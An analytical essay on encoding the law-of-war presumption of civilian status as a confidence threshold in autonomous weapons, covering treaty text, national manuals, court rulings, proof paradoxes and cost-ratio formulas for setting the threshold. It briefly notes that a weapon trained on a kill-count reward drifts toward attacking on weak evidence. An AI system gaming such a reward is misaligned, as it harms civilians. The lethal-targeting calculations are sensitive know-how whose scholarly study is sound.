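# The presumption of civilian status as a confidence threshold in autonomous targeting

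## The legal rule of doubt and how a weapon could apply it

Under the law of armed conflict, the presumption of civilian status requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. States put the rule into treaty form in 1977, and soldiers have applied it by judgement ever since. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets after activation without further human intervention, so it can apply the rule only through its software's computations. The usual proposal is a confidence threshold. The software estimates the probability that a person is a lawful target, and the weapon holds fire unless the estimate reaches a value its operators chose beforehand. A lawful target here is a fighter who is not out of action, or a civilian who is taking a direct part in the hostilities at that moment.

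### What the treaty requires

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, if there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, they "shall be considered to be a civilian". Mina Radončić and Ash Stanley-Ryan point out in the Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025) that the drafters deliberately chose "considered" over "presumed", though lawyers still speak of a presumption. They also report that the rule is generally accepted as customary law, which binds countries that haven't joined the Protocol, but that there is much less agreement on how much doubt is needed for the rule to apply.

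Article 52(3) sets out a narrower presumption for objects. It covers only those normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, so it does not apply to a military radar. In case of doubt, an attacker must presume that a covered object is not contributing to military action.

Both rules presuppose that someone has tried to find out what the target is. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is neither a civilian nor specially protected, and that nothing else in the Protocol prohibits attacking it. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) breaks this duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding what the target is in law, and confirming that the person or object about to be attacked is the one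 that was assessed. Because this is a duty of conduct, and "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, a careful attacker who turns out to be wrong has not necessarily broken the rule.

For a machine, the most important feature of the duty is that it applies to the particular person. In Sari's example, knowing that rocket launchers as a class are military objectives does not settle whether the object on the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. When operators launch a weapon to find its own targets, they do not yet have a particular person to assess. That assessment comes later, over the target area, and the weapon's software must make it if no human is there to do so.

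### Who is a civilian, and who loses protection

The Protocol lists the people who are not civilians and counts everyone else as a civilian. According to *Civilian person*, in the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a civilian in a war between states is anyone who neither belongs to the armed forces nor takes part in a *levée en masse*, the spontaneous taking up of arms by inhabitants against an invader. In a civil war, a civilian is anyone who belongs neither to the state's forces nor to an organised armed group.

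In law, a farmer and a schoolgirl are both civilians only because neither belongs to a listed group, so a classifier, the software that assigns labels to what a sensor records, has no civilian appearance to learn. A system that looked for civilian clothing and treated people without it as fighters would reverse the burden, and people would lose protection because their dress was unfamiliar. The software must look for evidence that a person is a lawful target and treat everyone else as protected. Sari recommends the same order to human attackers, for the same reason.

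Membership alone does not settle whether a person may be attacked, because civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's 2009 guidance, which remains controversial, sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must reach a threshold of harm, cause that harm directly, and have a "belligerent nexus", a link to the fighting between the parties. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, notes that the harm and its cause can be observed, while the nexus depends heavily on what the person intends. For example, a man digging beside a road may be burying a bomb or repairing a drain.

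Lawyers disagree about whether the presumption covers this kind of doubt. The Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, records a split among its experts over whether the presumption covers doubt about what a person is doing as well as doubt about who the person is. According to the Lieber Institute article, the American scholar Michael Schmitt has suggested that an attacker unsure whether a civilian's conduct amounts to participation could presume that it does. A programmer who followed him would need one default for the man by the road and another for a man whose membership of an armed group is uncertain.

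The opposite case is a soldier who has stopped being a lawful target. A soldier is *hors de combat*, or out of action, if he has surrendered or if wounds, sickness or unconsciousness have left him defenceless, provided he commits no hostile act. Article 50(1) does not protect him, since nobody doubts that he is a soldier. A separate prohibition in the Protocol protects him, as does the resulting duty to verify that no such prohibition applies. A weapon could identify a man as an enemy infantryman with near certainty and still have no lawful target, because he is lying wounded and defenceless. The threshold therefore has to apply to the label "lawful target" rather than "combatant", although "lawful target" is much harder to learn.

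### From sensor to attack

The following example uses invented figures to show how a weapon would apply the rule to one person.

Suppose a small armed drone films a figure walking on the road below. Its software first marks off a patch of the image and labels it a person rather than an animal or a post. A classifier trained on many labelled examples then compares the patch with the patterns it has learned, which might include size, clothing, movement and whatever the figure is carrying. It outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1 for the label "lawful target". Before launch, the operators set the engagement threshold, written τ (the Greek letter tau), at 0.95. If the score is 0.88, it is below the threshold, so the weapon does not fire and in effect treats the person as a civilian.

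A minute later the figure lifts a long object to the shoulder and there is a flash. The score rises to 0.97, above τ, and the weapon attacks. Sunlight on a metal tool might have raised the score in the same way.

The whole rule fits on a line:

attack only if *p* ≥ τ, and otherwise hold fire,

where *p* is the estimated probability that the person is a lawful target, given what the sensors have recorded. Holding fire is also the default when the score cannot be trusted, for instance because smoke has covered the lens.

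The comparison with τ is trivial to program. Nearly all the difficulty is in getting *p* right, and describing how *p* can go wrong requires a few terms.

A wrongful engagement, or false positive, is an attack on a person who is not a lawful target. A missed target, or false negative, is a lawful target whom the weapon does not attack. With a given classifier, raising the threshold τ leads to fewer wrongful engagements but more missed targets.

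A classifier is calibrated when its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 95 of every 100 people it scores at 0.95 are lawful targets. Calibration makes the error rate known but does not eliminate it. With τ at 0.95, the weapon attacks all 100 people, including the five or so who are not lawful targets.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to train and test the classifier and the data it receives in use. A classifier trained on summer footage of one army's uniforms may later receive footage of winter coats and a different army, and the calibration engineers measured beforehand may then no longer hold.

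A system that learns by trial and error adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. In a weapon, this mission reward might be the number of targets destroyed. If attacking earns reward and holding fire earns none, training pushes the system towards attacking, however weak the evidence for doing so.

### Who proposed the threshold

In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) argued that algorithms could compute doubt, or for a machine "the likelihood of being a lawful target", by assigning values to sensor data. Both taught at the United States Naval War College, and they were replying to Human Rights Watch, which had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons the year before. A child-sized target would substantially lower that likelihood, while a person carrying or firing a weapon would raise it. Schmitt and Thurnher called these examples overly simplistic and expected that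 developing algorithms to measure doubt precisely would be highly challenging.

A computed likelihood still needs a cut-off, and Schmitt and Thurnher described several ways to set one. Engineers could build in a fixed level of doubt at which the weapon would not attack, but commanders would then have to avoid using it where that level was unreasonable. Operators could instead set the level before each launch or adjust it remotely, for example after receiving intelligence that displaced civilians were in the area. In the most ambitious version, the weapon would change its own threshold in response to pre-programmed variables, and would attack despite more doubt when vehicles were moving towards friendly forces. This gives the weapon some control over how much doubt prevents an attack, which the basic proposal does not need.

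They also saw an advantage in machines. A weapon has no life to protect, so its operators can program it to wait until someone fires on it, and by then much of the doubt has gone. This is a good point, and it affects how high τ can reasonably be, because hesitating may get a soldier killed but would at worst destroy a drone, unless other people were relying on the drone for protection.

Vestner, who works at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that armed forces using such systems need to define the exact level of certainty that corresponds to an absence of doubt, and he gives 80% only as an illustration. He allows the level to vary with the situation, the target and the likely collateral damage, but never to fall below 50%, because uncertainty would then outweigh certainty. With a calibrated classifier, about 20 of every 100 people scored at exactly 0.80 would not be lawful targets.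 Vestner also writes that doubt can "easily be quantified". Producing a number is easy, but it is harder to determine whether that number measures doubt in the treaty's sense.

Sari argues that an automated system gives effect to the presumption if it withholds attack whenever its confidence in a match is too low, because Article 50(1) prescribes what must happen in case of doubt, not who or what must apply the standard. On this reading, whether a reasonable commander would accept the chosen confidence threshold is a question about the system and its programming. Sari reports that the ICRC disagrees, holding that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this task to a machine process.

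### The Harpy, and why people are harder

A similar arrangement already exists for objects. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, circles over an area until it finds an air-defence radar to strike. Operators program it before launch to fly to a chosen area, but they need not know where any radar is. The weapon searches the area for radar emissions and compares each signature with a stored library of hostile systems. If it finds a match, it dives at the emitter. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the weapon automatically aborts the attack.

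In Sari's analysis, people decide before the Harpy is launched that active hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, which signatures indicate them, and how certain a match must be. The weapon then applies that threshold to whatever it finds. Sari gives no figure for the threshold, and his Harpy is an ideal type modelled on the manufacturer's description. The example therefore shows how people and the weapon divide the work, but it provides little evidence of how well the weapon does its part.

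The division works for radars because the Harpy confirms its target by the feature that defines the category, the hostile emission. Sari contrasts it with a configuration based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb whose software learns what a type of target looks like and then looks for a match in camera images. Appearance is a proxy, so a match is only as reliable as the connection between looking like a mobile missile launcher and being one.

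The connection is weaker still for people. A uniform is a fair proxy for membership of an army, but many fighters wear none. Carrying a rifle does not prove that someone is a fighter, since people in war zones own guns for other reasons. The Lieber Institute article makes the same point about people who run at the sight of soldiers. Direct participation also depends partly on intent, which sensors cannot detect. A person's status can change within seconds, when he drops his weapon or is shot. The ICRC lists telling civilians from combatants and recognising the wounded and the surrendering among the tasks that autonomous weapons struggle with.

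Vestner cites trials on recognising surrender from raised hands, discarded weapons or a white flag as evidence that the technical problem is not impossible. But these trials deal with the most favourable case, in which the person is trying to be understood, unlike an unconscious soldier, who makes no gesture.

### What the public record contains

The autonomous weapons described in public sources mostly attack objects rather than people. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), they target missiles, radars, warships and similar objects, generally in places without civilians and often under human supervision, though the paper also describes these constraints as loosening. An August 2026 working paper (ICRC, 2026) still describes anti-personnel autonomous weapons as something states might develop. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons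 that target humans directly and limit the rest to objects that are military by nature.

Schmitt and Thurnher cited one anti-personnel project, a South Korean programme to develop lethal autonomous ground systems for patrolling the demilitarised zone. Decision-support systems are better documented. The American Project Maven detects and classifies objects in video and other intelligence, and Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks telephone, imagery and location data to suggest targets. Sari does not count such systems as autonomous weapons, because at least one human decision comes between their output and any attack.

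None of these accounts describes a fielded autonomous weapon that sorts people into lawful targets and others, with a stated threshold and measured error rates. Such a weapon may still exist, since armed forces have reasons to keep these figures secret.

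## How much doubt the law allows, and whether it can be a number

Article 50(1) does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. According to Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, the delegates who negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s debated the point but left it open, rejecting two proposals. Australia wanted the presumption to last until someone had established the person's status. Belgium and the United Kingdom wanted it to last until there were reasonable grounds for supposing that the person was about to commit a hostile act.

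It is fairly clear that an attacker may proceed despite some doubt but may not act on speculation alone. Armies have always attacked with some doubt remaining, and few attacks would be lawful if they could not. This means only that the engagement threshold τ lies below 1 and above some unstated floor. Governments have tried to narrow the range in their military manuals, but their answers differ.

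### The standards in the manuals

The strictest wording comes from the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, under which planners who have even "slight doubt" about a target must call for more information. According to Sari, critics widely reject this as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. As a rule for firing, it would raise τ to 0.99 or higher. But the sentence is about gathering information, and a weapon could apply it by using a second threshold above τ. Suppose τ is 0.95 and the second threshold is 0.99. A person scored at 0.97 falls between the two, so the drone circles for another look, if it can, before it attacks. This demand is much more realistic for a drone with an hour of fuel left than for a soldier under fire.

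France, Spain and NATO doctrine all ask for "reasonable certainty", which NATO uses to define positive identification, the last check before an attack. The cards that summarised the rules of engagement for American forces in Iraq used similar wording. Schmitt and Schauss warn against treating these formulas as statements of law, because commanders can, for reasons of policy, demand more certainty than the law requires. In 2013, for example, the White House required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. Sari also cites the researcher Merel Ekelhof's observation that a formal positive identification may rest on a single source that does not show whether the object is a lawful target.

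Under the British manual, a person gets the benefit of the doubt only where "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and this rule does not override the commander's duty to protect his troops or to preserve the military situation. How much doubt is substantial therefore depends partly on the danger to the attacker's own side, which is usually smaller when the attacker is a drone. Norway's standard, the only one of these already expressed as a probability, permits an attack only if the person is more likely than not a lawful target.

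The United States asks for an honest belief, held in good faith on the information available. This standard concerns how the decision-maker reached a conclusion more than how confident they must be in it. An officer who set τ at 0.90 without looking at the classifier's test results might fail the standard, while one who chose a lower value after studying them might meet it.

The table shows what these phrases might mean as values of τ. All the values except Norway's are invented interpretations of the wording, and the last column assumes a calibrated classifier.

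| Standard | Used by | Possible τ | Of 100 people scored exactly at τ, those who are not lawful targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than slight doubt | ICRC commentary | 0.99 | 1 |
| Reasonable certainty | France, Spain, NATO doctrine | 0.90 | 10 |
| No substantial doubt | United Kingdom | 0.70 | 30 |
| More likely than not | Norway | just above 0.50 | almost 50 |
| Good-faith belief | United States | no value follows | unknown |

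On these readings, a drone that scored a man at 0.75 would attack him under British settings and hold fire under French ones, even if the two allies were flying the same model. Another reader could put reasonable certainty at 0.80 or 0.95, and the manuals' wording would not settle which figure is right.

### The American manual from 2015 to 2023

The United States has not joined the Protocol, so its position rests on customary law. In the 2015 edition of its Law of War Manual, the Department of Defense wrote that under that law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects", and that no rule prevented commanders in doubtful cases from acting on the information they had.

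*2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), Michael Schmitt's post for the blog Articles of War, describes how the department came to reverse itself. In 2016 he, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman called the department's denial clearly mistaken. They proposed that the manual recognise a presumption at least where an officer had little or no reason to think a person was an enemy, where most of the evidence pointed to civilian status, or where the officer was not fairly confident that the person was a lawful target. The department did not adopt the proposal that year. In a 2019 handbook, the Army and the Marine Corps instructed their members to consider a person a civilian in case of doubt, but they presented this as a practice adopted for operational and policy reasons.

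The department changed its legal position in July 2023. Under the revised text, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. If nothing indicates that a person belongs to the armed forces, he counts as a civilian, and an attacker needs information that he is taking a direct part in hostilities before targeting him. The same section still allows attacks despite some doubt if commanders act in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and meet their duties to reduce incidental harm. What is reasonable may depend on the time available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage.

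In a criminal trial, the presumption of innocence determines which side must prove its case, and a separate rule, proof beyond reasonable doubt, determines how strong the proof must be. The 2023 revision supplied an equivalent of the first rule but did not set a standard of proof. A programmer could infer from it that the weapon must hold fire when it has no evidence, but could not derive a value for the threshold τ.

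Some of Schmitt's colleagues worried that soldiers who thought in terms of rebutting a presumption would become too cautious. Schmitt acknowledged this risk and hoped training would reduce it. The worry applies less to a machine, whose caution depends on the confidence threshold its operators choose.

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint doctrine on targeting to envisage systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon has not released the document, so outsiders cannot check how much certainty it requires of such systems.

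### The tests judges have used

Courts have mostly asked whether the attacker's belief was reasonable. In 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the trial of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, that an attacker may not attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the person is a combatant. In 2019 the judges in Radovan Karadžić's appeal applied a similar test to objects, asking whether the attacker could reasonably have believed that the object was contributing effectively to military action.

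An expert manual on air and missile warfare takes the same approach. Under its definition, doubt rules out an attack if it would make a reasonable attacker in the same position abstain. This is circular as an instruction to a programmer, who wants to know when a reasonable attacker would abstain. It is more useful for judging a choice afterwards, when a court could ask what the operators knew about the classifier's errors and whether relying on a given τ in that place was sensible.

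The Supreme Court of Israel was more demanding in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. Before an army attacks a civilian for taking a direct part in hostilities, the court required "information which has been most thoroughly verified" about his identity and activity, and it called the army's burden heavy. A high score does not amount to verification. If a drone's camera produced a score of 0.97 for a man with a long object on his shoulder, nobody would yet have verified anything, because the whole figure would come from a single source. Agreement from a second, independent source might barely change the score, but it would come closer to the verification the court required.

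### The case for choosing a number

Vestner wants armed forces to define the required certainty exactly and never set it below 50%. He expects software to make them choose a number, because a program can't apply a word like "reasonable" as a commander can without being given a value for it. He expects statistical certainty to replace the test of the reasonable commander when machines make the assessment, and probably to spread to human decisions as officers come to rely on the figures. Allies who share their procedures might settle on common thresholds. He concedes that some governments may prefer to keep the freedom that vague law gives them.

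A number has advantages that the phrase "reasonable certainty" lacks. Testers can check the classifier's calibration at 0.90, and an ally can ask why the value was not 0.95.

Vestner's floor, however, adds little protection. A program that chose the more likely label for each person would already hold fire at every score below 0.5, so with τ just above 0.5, Article 50(1) would change the outcome only in an exact tie. Norway's standard has the same weakness. For the rule of doubt to give civilians much more protection, τ must be well above the floor. Vestner allows τ to vary but gives no method for setting it.

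### The case against a fixed value

Schmitt and Schauss think it is a mistake to look for a single level of certainty. In their view, the more valuable a target is, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. They express this as an inequality, under which an attack is lawful when

V<sub>DE</sub> × P<sub>DE</sub> > V<sub>UH</sub> × P<sub>UH</sub>.

On the left, V<sub>DE</sub> is the value of the effect the attacker wants and P<sub>DE</sub> is the probability of achieving it. On the right, V<sub>UH</sub> is the weight given to the harm if the target turns out to be a protected person or object, and P<sub>UH</sub> is the probability of that harm.

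P<sub>DE</sub> is the product of the chance that the attacker has identified the target correctly, the chance that the attack kills, and the strength of the link between the death and the wanted effect. That link is weak if, for example, an insurgent group can replace a dead leader within days. P<sub>UH</sub> is the chance of misidentification multiplied by the chance that the attack kills.

In an invented example, a man in a building is 60% likely to be an insurgent commander and 40% likely to be a civilian. An attack would kill him with probability 0.9, the link to the wanted effect is 0.8, and the attacker values the effect at 10 and the death of a civilian at 4. The left side is 10 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 4.32 and the right side is 4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.44, so the inequality favours attack. If the man is instead 60% likely to be an ordinary fighter whose death is worth 2, the left side falls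 to 0.86 and the inequality favours holding fire, even though he is no more likely to be a civilian.

The same arithmetic can favour an attack below Vestner's floor. If the man is only 35% likely to be the commander, the left side is 2.52 and the right side is 2.34, so the inequality still supports attacking him even though he is probably a civilian. Schmitt and Schauss would not accept this as a calculation. They write that nobody can express the value of an effect mathematically, and they use the symbols only to show how the considerations depend on one another. But they accept that disrupting enemy command during a battle may justify an attack despite a significant likelihood of misidentification.

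They contrast their approach with two others. The American law professor Geoffrey Corn borrows his levels of certainty from the law on police searches. He would accept reasonable suspicion for ordinary military personnel and equipment, probable cause for objects that normally have civilian uses, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who may be taking a direct part in hostilities. For unconventional targets outside an area of active hostilities, he would require something like clear and convincing proof. A preponderance means more than 50%, so reasonable suspicion and probable cause are also below Vestner's floor.

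Adil Haque, a philosopher of law, also varies the certainty he requires but keeps a minimum of reasonable belief. The requirement rises quickly as the target's military value falls, because he holds that killing an innocent person is morally worse than sparing someone who may go on to kill. Before attacking three armed men who threaten nobody at that moment, a soldier should be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents. If the men seem about to attack a much larger group, a weaker belief is enough.

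Schmitt and Schauss defend their own version by analogy with proportionality, the rule that forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. One weakness of the analogy is that proportionality governs incidental harm in an attack on a lawful target, whereas the ban on attacking civilians makes no exception for valuable attacks. A baker whom a drone mistakes for a general is as much a civilian as one it mistakes for a private. But anyone deciding whether to attack under uncertainty has to weigh the risk of attacking a civilian against the risk of sparing a fighter. A rule that ignored the stakes would demand the same certainty about a man aiming a rocket at a school as about a man carrying rations.

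Sari agrees that it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on both the military advantage and the risk of misidentification. But he also accepts that a weapon can apply the presumption by using a confidence level its operators chose before launch. The two positions are compatible if the law sets no single level for all attacks but lets operators choose one for a particular mission.

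Varying τ with the situation therefore answers part of the objection. Operators could set τ at 0.98 for a street near a market and 0.90 for a trench line that civilians left months ago. They could also require more certainty when the drone can wait, which fits the ICRC's 2009 guidance that the standard of doubt must reflect the certainty an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances.

Someone must still compare the military value of a death with the life of a civilian, and if that comparison is guesswork, so is any τ derived from it. Timing is also a problem, because military value changes. According to Schmitt and Schauss, attacking troops who flee in disarray is usually worth less than attacking troops who are fighting. If an operator lowers τ at noon because of a battle, a drone may still be searching with that lower τ at two o'clock, after the battle has ended. Letting the weapon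 adjust τ itself, as Schmitt and Thurnher imagined, would solve the timing problem but would also leave the valuation to the software.

### When the evidence is about a group

All of these proposals, fixed or variable, depend on the assumption that a high enough probability removes the doubt that matters. A puzzle from the philosophy of legal proof gives reason to question it.

In 1977 the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a case in which a thousand people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid, and there are no tickets to show who they are. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. The probability that he did not pay is 0.501, and a civil court normally decides for the side whose case is more likely than not to be true. If that were enough, the organisers could win against every spectator in turn and collect 1,000 payments, 499 of them from people who had already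 paid. Most people think that the organisers should lose even the first case. A larger proportion of gatecrashers does not obviously help the organisers, because even with 950 they would have no evidence specific to the man they are suing.

A similar case can arise in targeting. Suppose, with invented figures, that an army has told residents to leave a street, and that 950 of the 1,000 men of military age who remain are lawful targets. A classifier that uses only the street, sex and apparent age gives every man a score of 0.95, and its scores are perfectly calibrated. With τ at 0.95, the weapon attacks all 1,000 men, including 50 who are not lawful targets.

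Suppose a classifier scores a second group of 1,000 men, in various places, at 0.95 because each appears to be aiming a rocket launcher. If these scores are also calibrated, 50 of the men are again not lawful targets. The number of wrongful engagements is the same, so someone who cares only about that number has no reason to prefer either classifier. But the second classifier's 50 mistakes were about what particular men were doing. The first used no information about anyone's conduct, so nothing a baker did while he stayed in the street could have lowered his score.

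The law already treats the two differently when humans make the decision. As Sari notes, the American manual does not accept being a military-aged male as sufficient basis for attack on its own. In the 2009 appeal of Dragomir Milošević, another commander at Sarajevo, the judges refused to let the character of an area decide whether attacks there were lawful, and required that civilians and combatants be distinguished case by case. A higher τ does not meet this objection, because if 995 of the 1,000 men in the street were lawful targets, the classifier would score each of them at 0.995.

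### What would justify a belief about one person

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, asks when a soldier or a machine knows who a person is. She begins with the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In one example, a soldier concludes that someone is a civilian because the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières is treating him. The conclusion happens to be true, but the reason is poor because the charity also treats fighters. A score based only on the street is open to a similar criticism, and the outcome is much worse if the score is wrong.

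One theory she reviews is Robert Nozick's, which holds that a belief counts as knowledge only if it tracks the facts. Roughly, this means the believer would have believed something different if the facts had been different. The street classifier fails this test because it would have given the baker 0.95 too. The launcher classifier does better because it would probably have given the man a lower score if he had been holding a length of pipe, unless the pipe looked very much like a launcher.

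Reliabilism is easier to satisfy. This theory counts a belief as justified if a reliable process produced it, even when the believer cannot explain the process. Devitt finds this attractive for neural networks, whose engineers often cannot explain individual decisions. But reliability alone does not rule out the street classifier, which is right 95% of the time. Virtue epistemology, a stricter related theory, also requires that the belief be true because of the believer's skill. An archer whose arrow hits the centre of the target only because of a gust of wind has not made a skilful shot. The street classifier fails this requirement because its accuracy comes mostly from who stayed behind, and its sensor has detected almost nothing about the man it is scoring.

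Devitt compares three designs. The first acts only on knowledge, and the second acts on rational belief, which may fall short of knowledge. The third acts on rational belief for low-risk tasks such as navigation, but requires knowledge, with appropriate human input, before it uses lethal force. Passing τ would then be enough to choose a route but not to kill someone. She also describes a drone that normally checks targets using its own vision software, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses communications and has only its own sensors, it may have to withdraw, whereas a plain threshold rule would let it continue as long as the score stayed high.

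It is hard to build a weapon that meets the stricter standard. A weapon cannot confirm before it fires that it has identified a target correctly, so engineers would have to rely on its record in a narrow, well-tested setting. Devitt's example of such a system is the Phalanx, a naval gun that tests whether an incoming object's speed and course fit those of a weapon. No comparable measurements separate lawful targets from other people, so a designer who applied the standard might find few situations in which a weapon could attack a person.

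### Do soldiers do any better?

Defenders of the threshold can reply that soldiers rely on generalisations too. A rifleman who fires at a man in enemy uniform assumes that people in that uniform are usually enemy soldiers. Armed forces have gone much further in signature strikes, which Vestner describes as attacks on people whose activities seem to fit a behavioural profile but whose individual identities are unknown. He expects software to judge direct participation in hostilities in a similar way. If all evidence about a person depends on what is generally true of people like him, it seems unfair to reject a machine for using such evidence and showing the percentage.

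The reply is right that no sharp line separates evidence about a group from evidence about a person, but the two differ in degree. A baker is unlikely to be wearing an enemy uniform, so the uniform is evidence about the person wearing it. Living on a particular street is weaker evidence, because a baker and an insurgent may both live there. Soldiers can also make the mistake of inferring a person's status from a group, which is why the American rule about military-aged males exists, but their mistakes do not make the inference lawful.

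A poor generalisation in software could operate in hundreds or thousands of weapons at once, whereas a soldier's affects the people he meets. This is why Devitt expects regulators to demand far more competence from machines than from humans. But engineers can also inspect software in ways that nobody can inspect a soldier. For example, they can hide the location and the person's apparent age from the classifier and see whether the score falls sharply.

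They could make that test a second condition for attack by measuring how much the evidence about the individual changes the odds that he is a lawful target. In the evacuated street, those odds are 950 to 50, or 19 to 1, before the sensor examines a man. If his score is 0.95, the odds are still 19 to 1, so the individual evidence has multiplied them by 1. In a market where one man in 20 is a lawful target, the odds start at 1 to 19. If a man there shoulders a launcher and his score rises to 0.95, the evidence has multiplied the odds by 361. Both men meet a threshold of 0.95, but only the second would meet an added requirement that the individual evidence multiply the odds by at least 10.

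Haque's idea of reasonable belief has a similar structure. For him, the evidence for attacking must clearly outweigh the evidence against, and the evidence must be weighty or reliable enough to justify forming any belief at all.

The second condition would require commanders to accept many missed targets in the places where lawful targets are most common. Suppose a man in the evacuated street is carrying something that might be a rifle, and this triples the odds that he is a lawful target, from 19 to 1 to 57 to 1. The probability is now about 98%, well above τ, but the weapon holds fire because the evidence about him is too weak.

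## Choosing the threshold from the cost of each error

The manuals do not set a value for τ, but operators can calculate one if they are willing to quantify the harm from each kind of error. Let H be the harm of a wrongful engagement and B the loss from a missed target, both measured in the same unit. The figures in the examples below are invented, and the calculations assume that the weapon's probability estimates are right.

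### From two costs to one number

Suppose a weapon has a man in view who is a lawful target with probability *p*. If it attacks, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)H, because 1 − *p* is the chance that he is not a lawful target. If it holds fire, the expected loss is *p*B. Attacking is the better choice when

*p*B > (1 − *p*)H.

Multiplying out the right side gives *p*B > H − *p*H. Adding *p*H to both sides gives *p*(H + B) > H, and dividing by H + B leaves *p* > H/(H + B). The threshold is therefore

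τ = H/(H + B).

Only the ratio of H to B matters, since doubling both leaves τ unchanged.

| H : B | Calculation | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 4 : 1 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 9 : 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 19 : 1 | 19/20 | 0.95 |
| 99 : 1 | 99/100 | 0.99 |

The table can also be read in reverse, to find the ratio a threshold implies. An officer who adopted Vestner's illustrative 80% would be treating a wrongful engagement as four times as bad as a missed target, whether or not he had thought about it. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the ratio about five times larger.

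The formula comes from general work on classifiers whose mistakes have unequal costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave a version with four costs, one for each combination of label and truth, and showed that the decision still depends on a single number. He noted that a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Similarly, a weapon with a cost ratio of 19 to 1 would not attack a man who is 90% likely to be a lawful target.

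Elkan also noted that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy, which amounts to using a threshold of 0.5. An engineer who accepts that default treats killing a civilian as no worse than letting a combatant escape. One remedy is to change the training data. By Elkan's formula, a threshold of 0.95 would require 19 copies of every civilian example. He advised against this for the standard methods he examined because it had little effect on them. He recommended training on the unaltered data and applying the threshold to the resulting probabilities.

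Schmitt and Schauss's inequality has the same form. In the earlier example, the commander's death was given a value of 10 × 0.8 = 8 and a civilian's death was given a weight of 4, so τ was 4/(4 + 8), or about 0.33. The inequality therefore favoured attacking a man who was only 35% likely to be the commander.

### Counting both losses from the same starting point

B is easy to get wrong because a missed target is a lost opportunity rather than direct damage. Elkan found this kind of mistake in a widely used set of German loan records. The data came with costs of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for a correct decision, such as refusing someone who would have defaulted. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever applied, so both refusals should have had the same cost.

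Holding fire likewise leaves things as they were, whether or not the man is a lawful target. Relative to holding fire, attacking a lawful target gains B and attacking anyone else loses H, which leads to the formula above. A planner who enters both a gain of B for killing a fighter and a loss of B for sparing him counts the same fighter twice. The condition for attacking then becomes 2*p*B > (1 − *p*)H, and τ falls to H/(H + 2B). If H is 19 times B, this lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.905 and nearly doubles the share of people scored exactly at the threshold who are not lawful targets, from 5% to 9.5%.

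### When the weapon can look again

The formula allows only two choices, attacking or holding fire. Chow's rule, named after the character-recognition researcher C. K. Chow, adds a third, which is to abstain at a fixed penalty when no label is probable enough.

For a weapon, abstaining could mean keeping the man in view until better evidence arrives. Let D be the cost of waiting, and suppose for simplicity that waiting always settles his status. Attacking at once is better than waiting only if (1 − *p*)H is less than D, so *p* must exceed 1 − D/H. Letting him go at once is better than waiting only if *p*B is less than D, so *p* must be below D/B. With H at 19, B at 1 and D at 0.5, the weapon attacks above 0.974, lets him go below 0.50 and keeps watching in between. If D is only 0.1, it attacks above 0.995.

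This gives a reason for the second, higher threshold that a weapon could use to follow the ICRC commentary on slight doubt. The 0.95 threshold is right only when taking another look would do more harm than good, for instance because the man is about to fire.

### What a missed target costs

H and B need a common unit, and one simple choice is lives. Let *n* be the average number of people a fighter would go on to kill if the weapon did not kill him. Let *k* be the number of such deaths that would be as bad as one wrongful killing. Then τ = *k*/(*k* + *n*). This leaves out other military gains, such as ground an army can take because he is dead.

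Suppose first that *k* is 1, so that a death the weapon causes counts the same as a death it fails to prevent. If a man carrying rations would kill 0.05 people on average, τ is 1/1.05, or about 0.95. If a man is about to fire a rocket that would kill 19 people in a shelter, τ is 1/20, or 0.05.

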